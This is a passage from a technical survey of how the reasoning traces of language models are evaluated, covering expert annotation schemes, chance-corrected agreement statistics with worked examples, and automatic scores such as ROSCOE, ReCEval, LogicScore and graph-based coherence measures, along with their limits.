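The annotators answered a yes-or-no question about each type of error. They also rated each trace as a whole from 1 to 5 for quality and for coherence, which here meant only that the text made sense and didn't contradict itself. The "coherency" error in the table is broader because it also includes conclusions without enough support, which are failures of validity.

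Some of the error types overlap. In the example given for a commonsense error, two children each need five nappy changes a day, and Jordan's wife does half of them. The model correctly works out that there are ten changes and that the wife does five, but then adds the two numbers and concludes that Jordan does 15. This could equally be called a logical error. On the school arithmetic problems, annotators found commonsense errors in 58 of 200 traces and arithmetic errors in only seven. This surprising result may be partly because a model that adds when it should subtract can still do the addition correctly, so annotators may not have counted the mistake as an arithmetic error.

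Golovneva and colleagues used experts to label reasoning traces because anonymous crowd workers labelled them inaccurately, even when paid an average of more than $30 an hour. The experts took about two and a half minutes per trace. Their labels later served as the standard for testing a set of automatic scores.

### Separating facts from logic

Jacovi and colleagues worked with short traces in which three models answered questions about general knowledge, sport and rough quantities, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Annotators considered each step in the following order:

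1. Relevance: could the step help to answer the question? An irrelevant step does not make the trace wrong.
2. Type: does the step introduce a fact, draw an inference from the question or earlier steps, or do both?
3. Logic: if the step draws an inference, is the inference correct?
4. Support: if the step introduces a fact, does a Wikipedia paragraph fully support it, partly support it, contradict it or do none of these? Annotators read up to three paragraphs, stopping when one fully supported or contradicted the step.

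Jacovi and colleagues made the fourth question a separate task, which different people could do, because checking a claim closely against a paragraph and thinking critically about an argument can interfere with each other.

Annotators judge logic as if every stated fact were true. One trace lists 39.53 million people for Texas and 39.24 million for California, followed by the conclusion that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two numbers, so the step counts as "logically correct" even though it is false. Similarly, when a step contains both a fact and an inference, annotators assume that the inference is right while they check the fact. Judging the two separately keeps them from counting one mistake twice.

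Annotating factual support separately from logic showed that missing support was the more common problem. In the main dataset, 77.3% of traces had a step without full support, while 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. An unsupported step can still be true, as were 21 of the 40 that Jacovi and colleagues checked. For many of these, the evidence paragraph was relevant, but the annotator also needed outside knowledge, such as what "ACM" stands for.

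Jacovi and colleagues had nearly every item labelled by five annotators from a pool of 13. The annotators also wrote a justification for each label, which took five to ten minutes per step. The main dataset has 1,002 answers containing 3,360 steps. Another 224 answers, 18% of the total, are in a separate set because the annotators disagreed too much about at least one step in each.

### Correcting agreement for chance

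The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. This measure is misleading when most items have the same label. In REVEAL's main dataset, 98.6% of steps are relevant. Two people who labelled the steps at random, each choosing "relevant" 98.6% of the time, would agree on about 97% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the agreement the two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two annotators label two sets of 100 steps and disagree on 16 steps in each set.

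| | Mostly valid steps | Evenly split steps |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from each annotator | 90 valid, 10 invalid | 50 valid, 50 invalid |
| Both choose valid | 82 | 42 |
| Both choose invalid | 2 | 42 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| pₒ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| pₑ | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| κ | 0.02 ÷ 0.18 = 0.11 | 0.34 ÷ 0.50 = 0.68 |

Raw agreement is 84% in both sets. But in the first set, the annotators agree on only two of the 18 steps that at least one of them called invalid, so their labels are nearly useless for finding errors.

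Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement, and Dₑ is the rate expected if labels were drawn at random from all the annotators' labels. In the first set, the annotators gave 180 "valid" labels and 20 "invalid" ones. Two labels drawn from these differ with probability 2 × 180 × 20 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.181, so α = 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.181 = 0.12. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can count close ratings as less of a disagreement than distant ones. By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha of at least 0.8 is reliable, and about 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions.

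Both statistics tend to fall when one label is rare, even if the annotators are just as careful. It is therefore hard to compare a kappa from a dataset with few errors with one from a dataset with many.

### How well annotators agree

Jacovi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic, well below the usual minimum. The final labels should be better than these figures suggest, because each is decided by a majority of five annotators, which is more dependable than any one annotator.

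Six annotators tested the physics study's scheme on 18 traces, after receiving nine worked examples and a training video. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 93.0% of cases and on whether the trace contained an error in 85.9%, but they chose the same first faulty step in only 43.4%. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. In the main study, 65% of answers were right and 45% of traces contained an error. If the pilot traces were similar, kappa would be about 0.85 for the answer and 0.72 for the presence of an error, so people could reliably tell whether a trace contained an error but could not reliably locate the first one.

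The pilot also asked annotators to rate coherence, but 92.2% of the 103 ratings were identical. Two annotators who each gave that rating this often would agree at least 85% of the time by chance. Another question asked for the type of error, and two categories accounted for 74.5% of the answers. The researchers dropped both questions.

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from reasoning traces for multiple-choice questions and asked two annotators which option, if any, the reasoning supported. The annotators also judged whether each trace was logically coherent and contained enough information to answer the question.

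| Judgement | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer the trace supports | 80% | 33% | 0.70 |
| Whether it has enough information | 79% | 55% | 0.53 |
| Whether it is coherent | 69.7% | 50% | 0.39 |

The first two judgements have almost the same raw agreement, but annotators are less likely to agree by chance when there are several options. With only 72 annotations, the kappas are rough estimates. Ovalle and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their protocol captures consistent human judgements of reasoning quality. The data support this conclusion for identifying the answer, but an agreement of 0.39 is too weak to support it for coherence.

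Agreement also varies within a trace. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), two reviewers scored six stages of models' reasoning about brain scans. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.65 to 0.94 on the first five stages and fell to 0.31 on the last, where the model combines its findings. The sample had only 60 steps, but a conclusion drawn from several findings is plausibly harder to judge than a single observation.

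Annotators can locate errors more reliably in agent runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked three annotators to find the step that decided each run's failure. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.67 on longer runs with more code. *CodeTracer* reports 0.73 for a similar judgement. The decisive step may be easier to find than the first false statement in a physics derivation because agents take distinct actions and the annotators knew that the run had failed. On the longer runs in *TRAJDEBUG*, agreement was only 0.38 when annotators classified what the faulty step conflicted with, such as the task or an earlier step.

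Annotators agree more when they don't have to judge correctness. When Lee and colleagues had annotators label each step's function, such as planning or reasoning, alpha exceeded 0.8. One author had already divided the traces into steps for everyone, which removed another possible source of disagreement.

### What disagreement means

Careless annotation can cause low agreement. It probably would have done so for Golovneva and colleagues if they had kept their crowd workers. Written justifications help detect carelessness, because a careful annotator can usually explain an unusual label.

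Unclear rules also cause annotators to disagree. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed the disputed steps and their justifications, and recorded one or more likely reasons for each dispute. For 23.6% of the disputed factual steps, a likely reason was that the rating categories were not clearly defined, such as where partial support ends. Among disputed logical steps, 42.3% involved a calculation or a unit and 28.8% followed an invalid inference. Jacovi and colleagues think better instructions could settle some of these cases.

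Annotators sometimes lack the information they need. Li and colleagues asked experts whether a model had abandoned an approach that could still have worked, and in 11 cases the experts couldn't tell from the surrounding text. After seeing the steps that had led to the approach and a program's verdict on whether it could still succeed, they reached a decision in nine of those cases and agreed with the program in seven. Because the experts saw the earlier steps and the verdict together, it is unclear how much the steps alone would have helped.

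Other disagreements reflect real ambiguity about what a writer may leave unsaid, such as where the 12 in trace E came from. World knowledge was the most common reason for disputes about factual steps in REVEAL, at 25.6%. The physics study found that either of two neighbouring steps could often be defended as the first error. If one step chooses an unsuitable formula and the next derives a false value from it, annotators can reasonably disagree about where the argument failed. A stricter rule would make them agree by imposing one of two reasonable standards.

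The same is true of repetition. Li and colleagues showed one annotator 45 steps that restated earlier content but did not count as repetition under their scheme. The annotator labelled 21 of them as repetition, mostly where the model repeated its own results and seldom where it repeated the question.

### Remedies and their limits

Pilot rounds can expose bad questions before the main annotation begins. Jacovi and colleagues ran three, and the physics study used its pilot to decide how to treat exploration. But a question that nearly all annotators answer the same way may still be worth keeping. The physics traces, for example, came from leading models and may simply have been coherent, in which case the coherence rating could still be informative for weaker models.

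Many studies take a majority vote and remove cases without a clear winner. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the dataset easier than the material it came from. Some close votes can still remain. Jacovi and colleagues set a step aside if no label got three of the five votes. A logical step can only be labelled correct or incorrect, so one label always gets at least three votes when all five people answer, and a 3–2 split can stay in the main dataset.

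*LSR-Ben* (2026), which uses logic and science problems, has three people look for the first error in each solution. When they disagree, they see one another's labels and reasons. This can correct an oversight, but any agreement they then reach is not evidence that people judge the steps alike independently. *LSR-Ben* also excludes solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators found no error. The annotators may have missed an error, or the reference answer may be wrong, as it was for 16 of the 99 questions that the physics researchers reviewed closely. Excluding these solutions keeps doubtful labels out of the dataset but hides how often people miss errors.

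Another remedy is to have one person settle disputes. For the physics study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and two language models separately debated all of them. When both groups named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which group had proposed each label. This reduced bias towards either group, but the author decided the labels for 16 of the 24 traces that had a right answer despite a reasoning error, the hardest kind to judge.

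Researchers can also count two labels as agreeing if they are at most one step apart. In the physics pilot, this raised agreement on the location of the error from 43.4% to 64.3%. Some of that rise is due to chance, since two people choosing at random from ten steps would pick the same one 10% of the time and come within one step 28% of the time. When the study applied the same tolerance to AI monitors, correcting for chance removed almost all of their improvement.

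Language models can do some of the labelling, and whether they agree can guide human review. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two models from different companies label each step of reasoning about audio, and their agreement or disagreement determines the kind of human review. Using different models lowers the risk that both make the same mistake but doesn't eliminate it. Agreement between models varies greatly by task. Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between two models that labelled traces of agents answering questions. In *BenchTrace* (2026), kappa between two models classifying agents' failures ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks, and human experts resolved the conflicts.

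When the ambiguity is real, it may be better to keep the annotators' disagreement. Jacovi and colleagues published all five labels for each judgement, along with the written reasons and the disputed cases. Anyone testing an automatic scorer can then check whether it makes mistakes on steps where annotators agreed or on steps where they disagreed.

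## Automatic scores from similarity, entailment and information gain

Expert annotation is too slow for the thousands of traces a developer may want to compare, so researchers have tried to compute scores from the text itself. Much of the later work builds on two suites of scores, ROSCOE (2022) and ReCEval (2023). Both predate today's reasoning models and were tested on short traces. Most of the scores need only the question and the trace, not a reference solution.

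### ROSCOE

Golovneva and colleagues built ROSCOE to catch the nine error types they had drawn up for their annotators. It contains 18 scores, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Some measure similarity of meaning, some detect contradictions, and some measure only grammar and fluency.

The similarity scores rely on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and its training makes texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ROSCOE compares a step with every sentence of the question, keeps the highest cosine and rescales it:

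alignment = [1 + max cos(step, source sentence)] ÷ 2

Suppose a trace about Maya's pens includes a remark about the weather, and the remark's cosine similarity with every sentence of the question is 0. Its alignment is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5 even though it is unrelated to the question, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a step is half right.

The Faithfulness-Step score is the mean alignment of all the steps. Despite its name, it is meant to measure groundedness. Taking the mean hides isolated faults. If nine steps have an alignment of 0.9 and the tenth is the remark about the weather, the trace still scores 0.86.

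Self-Consistency uses an NLI model to look for contradictions between steps:

Self-Consistency = 1 − (highest contradiction probability between any two steps)

If the NLI model gives one pair of steps a contradiction probability of 0.9, the trace scores 0.1, however good its other steps are. A similar score compares each step with each sentence of the question. Both scores check only pairs, so they can miss a contradiction among three statements. For example, "Maya is taller than Tom", "Tom is taller than Ann" and "Ann is taller than Maya" cannot all be true, but any two of them can be true together.

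Some of ROSCOE's scores need a reference solution. One of these, Missing Step, finds the closest match in the trace for each reference step and reports the lowest of these alignments. If the reference is "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8.", trace A matches it exactly and scores 1. Trace E leaves out the multiplication. If its closest step has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the missing step, the trace scores 0.8. A correct solution by another method could also score low.

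### ReCEval

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treats a trace as an informal proof in which each step should be correct and bring the reader closer to the answer.

ReCEval first splits each step into smaller claims, using a program that finds who did what to whom in a sentence. It then labels one claim as the conclusion and any others as premises. In "Maya pays £20 for pens costing £12, so she gets £8 change", the part before the comma is the premise and the rest is the conclusion. The conclusion usually comes last, but a claim that immediately follows "because" or "since" counts as a premise.

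ReCEval scores correctness within a step as the probability, according to an NLI model, that the premises entail the conclusion. A neutral conclusion gets a low score, so invented claims are penalised. This standard is strict because people often leave out obvious premises. Prasad and colleagues also offer a looser version that measures how much the premises help a language model predict the conclusion.

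Correctness across steps is 1 minus the highest probability that a conclusion contradicts any sentence of the question or any earlier conclusion. Checking everything earlier makes a difference. On one test set with planted negations, the correlation between this score and the errors was 0.90, but it fell to 0.79 when the program looked back only one step. (The correlation measure is explained below.)

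ReCEval compares only the conclusion of each step with the question, so its result can depend on how a trace is worded. If the false statement "Each pen costs £2" is a step by itself, ReCEval can find that it contradicts the question. If the trace instead says "Each pen costs £2 and Maya buys 4, so they cost £8", the false price is a premise. ReCEval then compares only the £8 with the question, and detecting the error requires arithmetic.

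### Information gain

To judge whether a step is informative, ReCEval measures how much easier it makes the answer to predict:

information gain = log₂(probability of the answer after the step ÷ probability before it)

If a step raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, its information gain is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. A step that leaves the probability at 0.6 has a gain of 0, and one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3 has a gain of −1 bit.

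This is a form of pointwise V-information, where V is the family of models that supplies the probabilities. In classical information theory, a valid deduction adds no information. The question about Maya already determines that she gets £8, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from being told that the pens cost £12. But a weaker model might not be able to multiply and subtract in one go, so the intermediate total is useful to it. Prasad and colleagues mostly used T5-large, which is small by current standards, and trained it on good reasoning traces. A stronger model could assign the same step a very different gain.

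Their implementation also averages the log-probability over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text to be predicted. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, that text is the question followed by the answer. If the text has 40 tokens and a step changes the probability of only the answer token, averaging reduces a gain of 1.58 bits to 0.04. A step that just repeats words from the question may score well because it makes the question easier to predict.

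ReCEval measures information gain towards the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. It therefore needs no answer key, but it can give a high score to a step that strongly supports a wrong answer.

On each of its metrics, ReCEval gives a trace the score of its worst step. This suits proofs, since one bad inference can invalidate a proof, but it works less well for long traces. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of good steps as bad, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of flawless five-step traces and 64% of flawless fifty-step traces.

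Good traces can also score poorly on informativeness. In EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with human-written chains of deductions, about 27% of the chains had at least one step with zero or negative gain. When Prasad and colleagues inserted a useless step, between 35% and 39% of the altered chains still had a positive gain at every step. The score finds useless steps better than guessing would, but a single low gain is weak evidence that a step is useless.

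### The scores applied to three traces

Traces A, B and C from the first section show what these scores can and cannot detect. ReCEval needs premises and conclusions, so suppose the traces are written in words. Trace A becomes "Maya buys 4 pens at £3 each, so they cost £12. She pays £20 for pens costing £12, so she gets £8 change." Trace B has £14 instead of £12. Trace C begins with "Each pen costs £2", then gives a total of £8 and change of £12.

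The cosines and probabilities behind the next table are invented for illustration. Each step's highest cosine with the question is 0.6 and then 0.4 in both A and B, and 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4 in C. The probability of the trace's own answer goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9 in A, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.9 in B, and from 0.05 to 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9 in C. The NLI model is assumed to be able to do the arithmetic.

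| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness-Step | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Self-Consistency | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Entailment within a step (lowest) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| No contradiction with anything earlier (lowest) | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Information gain in bits (lowest) | 0.58 | −1.00 | 0.58 |

(C's first step has no premise, so the entailment row covers only its other two steps.)

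C, the only trace that misstates the question, scores best on Faithfulness-Step because a sentence about the price of a pen resembles the question even when the price is wrong. All three traces pass Self-Consistency, including B, because its two false calculations don't contradict each other.

ReCEval catches both faulty traces here. C's price contradicts the question, and B's conclusions don't follow from their premises. But B fails those two tests only because the NLI model in the example can multiply and subtract, which real NLI models do poorly. Information gain also penalises B, since a total of £14 points towards £6 change. It gives C the same score as A, because C's steps lead to C's own answer of £12.

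### Somers' D

To test a scorer, researchers compare its scores with known errors. Both suites report the result as Somers' D, a correlation based on ranking. Take every possible pair of one trace with a given error and one without it. The scorer ranks a pair correctly if it gives the trace without the error the higher score. Then:

D = (correctly ranked pairs − wrongly ranked pairs) ÷ all such pairs

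With 10 faulty traces and 10 sound ones, there are 100 pairs. If the scorer ranks 80 correctly and 15 wrongly, and ties the other 5, D is (80 − 15) ÷ 100 = 0.65. A perfect scorer gets 1, one that ranks at random gets about 0, and one that always scores the faulty trace higher gets −1. Without ties, the share of correctly ranked pairs is (1 + D) ÷ 2, so a D of 0.36 means 68% of pairs are in the right order. For ratings on a scale, such as overall quality from 1 to 5, only pairs that people rated differently are counted.

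Golovneva and colleagues chose Somers' D over the better-known Kendall's tau because most pairs of yes-or-no labels are tied, and ties keep some versions of tau below 1 even for a perfect scorer.

### Results on planted and real errors

For their main test, Golovneva and colleagues took correct reasoning and planted errors in half of it, for example by repeating a step, negating a statement or changing a number. ROSCOE's better group of similarity scores exceeded 0.9 on four of the six datasets and reached a perfect 1.0 on a set of commonsense explanations. The perfect score was for detecting duplicated steps, which is about the easiest task for a similarity score. The contradiction scores reached only 0.33 on competition mathematics.

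The correlations were lower for real errors that experts had labelled. On GSM8K, the best correlation was 0.638, which means that about 82% of pairs were in the right order. The best correlations on the other four datasets ranged from 0.535 to 0.824.

Even these figures overstate ROSCOE's performance, because each is a maximum over the error types and over the scores in a group, so a high figure means only that some score detected some type of error. With embeddings that Golovneva and colleagues had trained further, ROSCOE's best similarity result on GSM8K was 0.514. Prasad and colleagues later published separate GSM8K results for each error type, and the same group of scores got 0.51 for redundancy and 0.15 for logical errors. The 0.514 is therefore almost certainly a result for detecting redundant information.

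On GSM8K, ROSCOE's correlation with experts' ratings of overall quality was at best 0.28, and ReCEval reached 0.36. This means that the share of pairs of traces put in the right order rose from 64% to 68%. On DROP, a set of reading questions that often involve counting or arithmetic, Prasad and colleagues report an improvement from 0.19 to 0.22, although their results table gives ROSCOE's best as 0.20. Fewer than a fifth of the DROP traces have more than one step, so they are a poor test of how well a metric judges the connections between steps.

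On GSM8K, ReCEval's best result for logical errors was 0.25, compared with 0.22 for ROSCOE. For arithmetic errors, ReCEval's best result was 0.32 and ROSCOE's was 0.44, but neither was statistically significant because the annotators had found so few of these errors. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a calculator for arithmetic errors.

ReCEval also uses its scores to select answers. FLAN-T5-XXL generated 20 reasoning traces for each GSM8K problem, and the highest-ranked trace supplied the answer. Accuracy rose from 17.3% for the model's single default answer to 20.5% with ReCEval, compared with at most 19.0% with ROSCOE. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't include a majority vote among the 20 answers.

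### Why planted errors flatter a metric

A planted error can leave clues unrelated to reasoning. In EntailmentBank, correct chains copy many of their premises word for word from the material supplied with the question. In one example, the material includes "Earth is a kind of planet", and the planted error changes the copy to "earth is not a planet". A program can detect this change by comparing the sentence with its source.

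Prasad and colleagues removed the clue by planting errors only in statements derived within the chain, such as "moon orbits earth". The next table gives Somers' D for both versions of the test. A swap exchanges a conclusion with one of its premises.

| Planted error | ROSCOE alignment scores, original test | ROSCOE, harder test | ReCEval correctness, original test | ReCEval, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
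| Invented statement | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Negation | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Swap | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The harder test comes from ReCEval's developers, who had an interest in the result. But the explanation is convincing, and ReCEval also lost much of its ability to detect swaps.

ROSCOE also had an advantage on planted errors because its developers had trained its embedding model on examples of them. The training moved the vector for a question away from the vectors for damaged versions of its solution. On ASDIV, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, this raised the alignment result from 0.515 to 0.879. The gain didn't carry over to real errors. On four of the five datasets with expert labels, including GSM8K, ROSCOE did better with an embedding model without this training.

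Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, tested the metrics on a different set of planted errors. Five models wrote fact-checking traces for 8,600 political claims, and the researchers damaged each trace in up to six of 14 ways. ROSCOE's similarity scores had correlations of about 0.10 to 0.14 with the amount of damage, while its contradiction scores and ReCEval stayed below 0.05. Three experts also rated 600 traces from other datasets. ReCEval's correlation with their ratings was 0.26 on StrategyQA, which has questions that need background knowledge, but only 0.05 on GSM8K, where ROSCOE's average correlation was slightly negative.

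Nandi and colleagues conclude that ROSCOE is tied to the particular errors it was designed to detect. The same objection may apply to their own metric, MarODE, which scored between 0.24 and 0.29 on the damaged traces. Most of its success comes from a component that checks whether each step resembles its neighbours more than it resembles distant steps. That component would respond strongly to disrupted order, which is one kind of damage in the test. The experts' ratings are better evidence for MarODE. It beat both older suites on three of the four datasets, though its correlations with the ratings were still weak, between 0.17 and 0.34.

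### Thresholds and raw similarity

Somers' D measures only whether a scorer ranks traces correctly within one dataset. A user who wants to reject bad traces also needs a cut-off, and Golovneva and colleagues found that cut-offs do not transfer between datasets. On EntailmentBank, a cut-off of about 0.95 on one similarity score separates traces with a repeated step from clean ones. The same cut-off would reject nearly every trace in the commonsense set, including the clean ones. The typical score depends on how closely the writing in a dataset follows its questions, so users have to recalibrate the cut-off on labelled examples from each new task.

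*OncoReason* (2025) applied raw cosine scores to reasoning traces for 25,000 cancer patients. The average similarity between steps was 0.463, which the paper takes as a sign that consecutive steps "maintain logical continuity". Without labelled errors or a comparison with faulty traces, the score can't support this conclusion, because two consecutive steps about the same tumour could be similar and still contradict each other.

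Embedding similarity may not match human judgements of which traces are alike. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) tested two current embedding models on 45 traces, five for each of nine questions, after people had confirmed that the five traces for each question were similar. When given one trace, the models found 13.3% and 22.2% of the other four among their ten best matches. Picking ten of the other 44 traces at random would find about 23%. The traces came from a system of several cooperating models, so the result may not apply to short mathematical solutions.

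ROSCOE is still in use. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) uses its scores to describe the attributes of rationales. Ling and colleagues used four of the scores to evaluate CRAFT, a method for improving traces after a model has written them, and CRAFT's traces scored higher on all four in every setting. But none of the four tests whether a step follows from the steps before it. Two measure grammar and fluency, and the others measure similarity to the question and the absence of contradictions with it.

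*EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) replaces embeddings with the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. It averages these probabilities over each step and measures how much they change from one step to the next, on the theory that large changes indicate incoherent reasoning. Classifiers trained on these changes predicted whether the final answer was right with an F1 score of up to 0.88 on competition mathematics, but only 0.63 to 0.70 on medical questions.

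Freja and colleagues compare the 0.88 with F1 scores of about 0.5 for ROSCOE, but the ROSCOE figures come from another paper. They also say their method needs no training labels, although its classifiers learn from traces labeled by whether the answer was right. Such a classifier learns to predict right answers, so approving trace B would be correct by that standard.

### LogicScore

Scoring steps one at a time can also miss gaps between them. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The model replies that the guitarist was Steve Stevens, that he released an album called *Atomic Playboys*, and that Warner Bros. Records belongs to Warner Music Group, and it concludes that the owner is Warner Music Group. Each statement may have a source, but no step connects Stevens with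 Warner Bros. Records.

Their method, LogicScore, looks for such gaps in long answers to questions that combine several facts. A language model breaks the answer into short statements and identifies the two things that each statement connects. The program then starts from the reference answer and works backwards, moving between statements that mention the same thing, until it reaches something named in the question. This gives three scores:

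- Completeness is 1 if the program finds a path and 0 if it doesn't.
- Essentiality is the number of statements on the path divided by the number of statements in the answer. It is 0 if there is no path.
- Determinateness is 1 if a language model that sees only the question and the long answer arrives at the same short answer.

The *Top Gun* answer gets 0 for Completeness and Essentiality. It could still get 1 for Determinateness, because a reader can guess the intended conclusion.

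This pattern is common. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 94.1% for Determinateness but 59.2% for Completeness. GPT-5.1 averaged 87.8% and 60.1%. Their Essentiality scores were 39.0% and 27.3%, but both missing paths and extra statements lower this score. Dividing Essentiality by Completeness gives the average share of statements that were on the path when there was one, about 66% for Gemini and 45% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 left gaps about as often as Gemini but included more material outside the path.

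Extra material may give useful context or check a result, so it isn't necessarily a fault. Ranking models by Essentiality would favour terse answers. On HotpotQA, another dataset of this kind, the small Qwen3-1.7B had a higher Essentiality than Gemini 3 Pro (50.1% to 39.7%) despite finding fewer complete paths.

Yan and colleagues compared LogicScore with human judgements on 100 answers. On Completeness, its overlap with the human judgements was 91.5% on one dataset and 97.9% on another, compared with 84.2% and 81.8% for a language model asked to judge directly. The program evidently finds connections much as people do, but the connections may not be logically valid, and Yan and colleagues say explicitly that a path is not a proof. The search matches names and ignores what the statements say about them, so adding "Steve Stevens never recorded for Warner Bros. Records" to the example could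 complete the path.

### Graph-based coherence scores

LogicScore's path is a simple kind of graph. Several other methods from 2026 build a graph of the whole trace, as ReasoningFlow does. *LCoT-GV* (2026) uses an NLI model to link each step to up to three earlier steps that best support it and two that most strongly contradict it. A neural network then learns from these graphs to classify steps as right or wrong.

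Links between pairs of steps can't show that a conclusion needs several premises at once. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) therefore links each step to a set of earlier steps that, together with the question, are enough to derive it. In a trace that multiplies 4 by 3, adds £2 for a notebook and subtracts the total from £20, the total depends on both prices. This structure is closer to the definition of coherence, but its accuracy depends on correctly judging which steps can be derived from which. In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026), a language model makes a similar judgement by rating from 0 to 1 how well each step follows from the steps it is linked to. A step with no links to earlier steps counts as coherent by default, so "Each pen costs £2" would pass this test.

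The shape of a graph can help predict failure. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains a predictor on the links, their types and their strengths, but not on the words. Such a predictor might learn, for example, that traces with many abandoned branches tend to fail. In both trace A and trace B, the second step builds on the first, so the predictor couldn't tell them apart if their links had the same type and strength.

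*TRACE* (2026) scores the structure of an argument using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides arguments into parts such as claims and the grounds for them. Fixed rules penalise certain parts and certain moves between them. The score correlated strongly with accuracy (0.74) across 7 models and 39 benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that it measures reasoning, because such a measure is most useful when the reasoning and the answer differ in quality.

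The word "coherence" can also refer to agreement between traces. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, have a model answer each question 20 times and turn every trace into a graph. They measure the distance between each pair of graphs, based on their structure, the meaning of their steps and their conclusions, and compute a Graph Reasoning Coherence Score:

GRCS = 1 ÷ (1 + mean distance)

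A mean distance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8. If a model wrote trace B 20 times, every distance would be 0 and the score would be a perfect 1, even though both of its steps are wrong.

The score, which rises with agreement between traces, was negatively correlated with faithfulness in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Revalor and colleagues measured faithfulness by whether the model needed the whole trace to reach its answer, and they recommend the score as a warning sign of less faithful reasoning. One explanation they give is that a model can confidently repeat the same flawed shortcut. But they also argue that invented facts and lucky guesses make the graphs differ more, which would lower the score and produce the opposite correlation. The correlation was weaker for the most capable of the three models, a version of DeepSeek-R1. All the traces were limited to six steps.

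Agreement may be more useful for choosing between traces. Revalor and colleagues compared the usual majority vote with a similarity rule, which picks the trace most similar to the others. Among questions that only one method got right, the reasoning was sound, on average, in 79.5% of those the similarity rule got right and 57.6% of those the vote got right. However, the similarity rule reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 7.6 percentage points for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

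## Where entailment scores miss errors, and what logic solvers add

An entailment score measures validity only if the NLI model detects entailment reliably and is given the premises it needs. Both conditions often fail on reasoning traces, so a faulty step can score high and a sound step can score low.

### Why entailment scores go wrong

A valid inference from a false premise should get a high entailment score. Trace C misstates the price of a pen, but both of its calculations should score well, and only a comparison with the question shows that the price is wrong. If the trace had instead relied on a false claim that isn't covered in the question, such as "a pound is 10 pence", the comparison would not reveal the error, and catching it would take an outside source.

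Scoring Trace B requires arithmetic, which NLI models do poorly. An NLI model may give "4 pens at £3 each cost £14" a similar score to the true sentence, because the two differ by only one digit. It can also reject a correct calculation.

A third problem is that people leave out premises their readers can supply. "Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023" seems complete, but it relies on the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. A strict score like ReCEval's would penalise the omission, while a score loose enough to allow it might also accept steps that depend on a false assumption.

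Some conclusions follow only from several earlier steps combined. Maya's £8 change follows from the £20 she pays and the £12 the pens cost, but neither fact entails it alone. A scorer that compares the conclusion with one earlier step at a time should therefore label both pairs neutral. Giving the scorer all the earlier steps at once avoids this in principle, but the input grows with the trace, and much of it is irrelevant to the step being scored.

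Scores that check only for contradictions, like ROSCOE's Self-Consistency, don't penalise neutral pairs, so they miss claims that are unsupported but not contradicted. "Maya buys the pens for her brother" passes because nothing in the question rules it out. A trace made up entirely of such claims could get a perfect score.

Even accurate scores for every step can miss a fault in the trace as a whole. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) calls a trace locally sound if the evidence supports its steps, and globally sufficient if it addresses the question and establishes the submitted answer. "Maya buys 4 pens. She pays with £20." is locally sound, but it doesn't establish that she gets £8 in change, a fault the paper calls incomplete reasoning. The paper also describes answer decoupling, in which the trace establishes the right answer but the model submits a different one.

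### REVEAL's test of checkers

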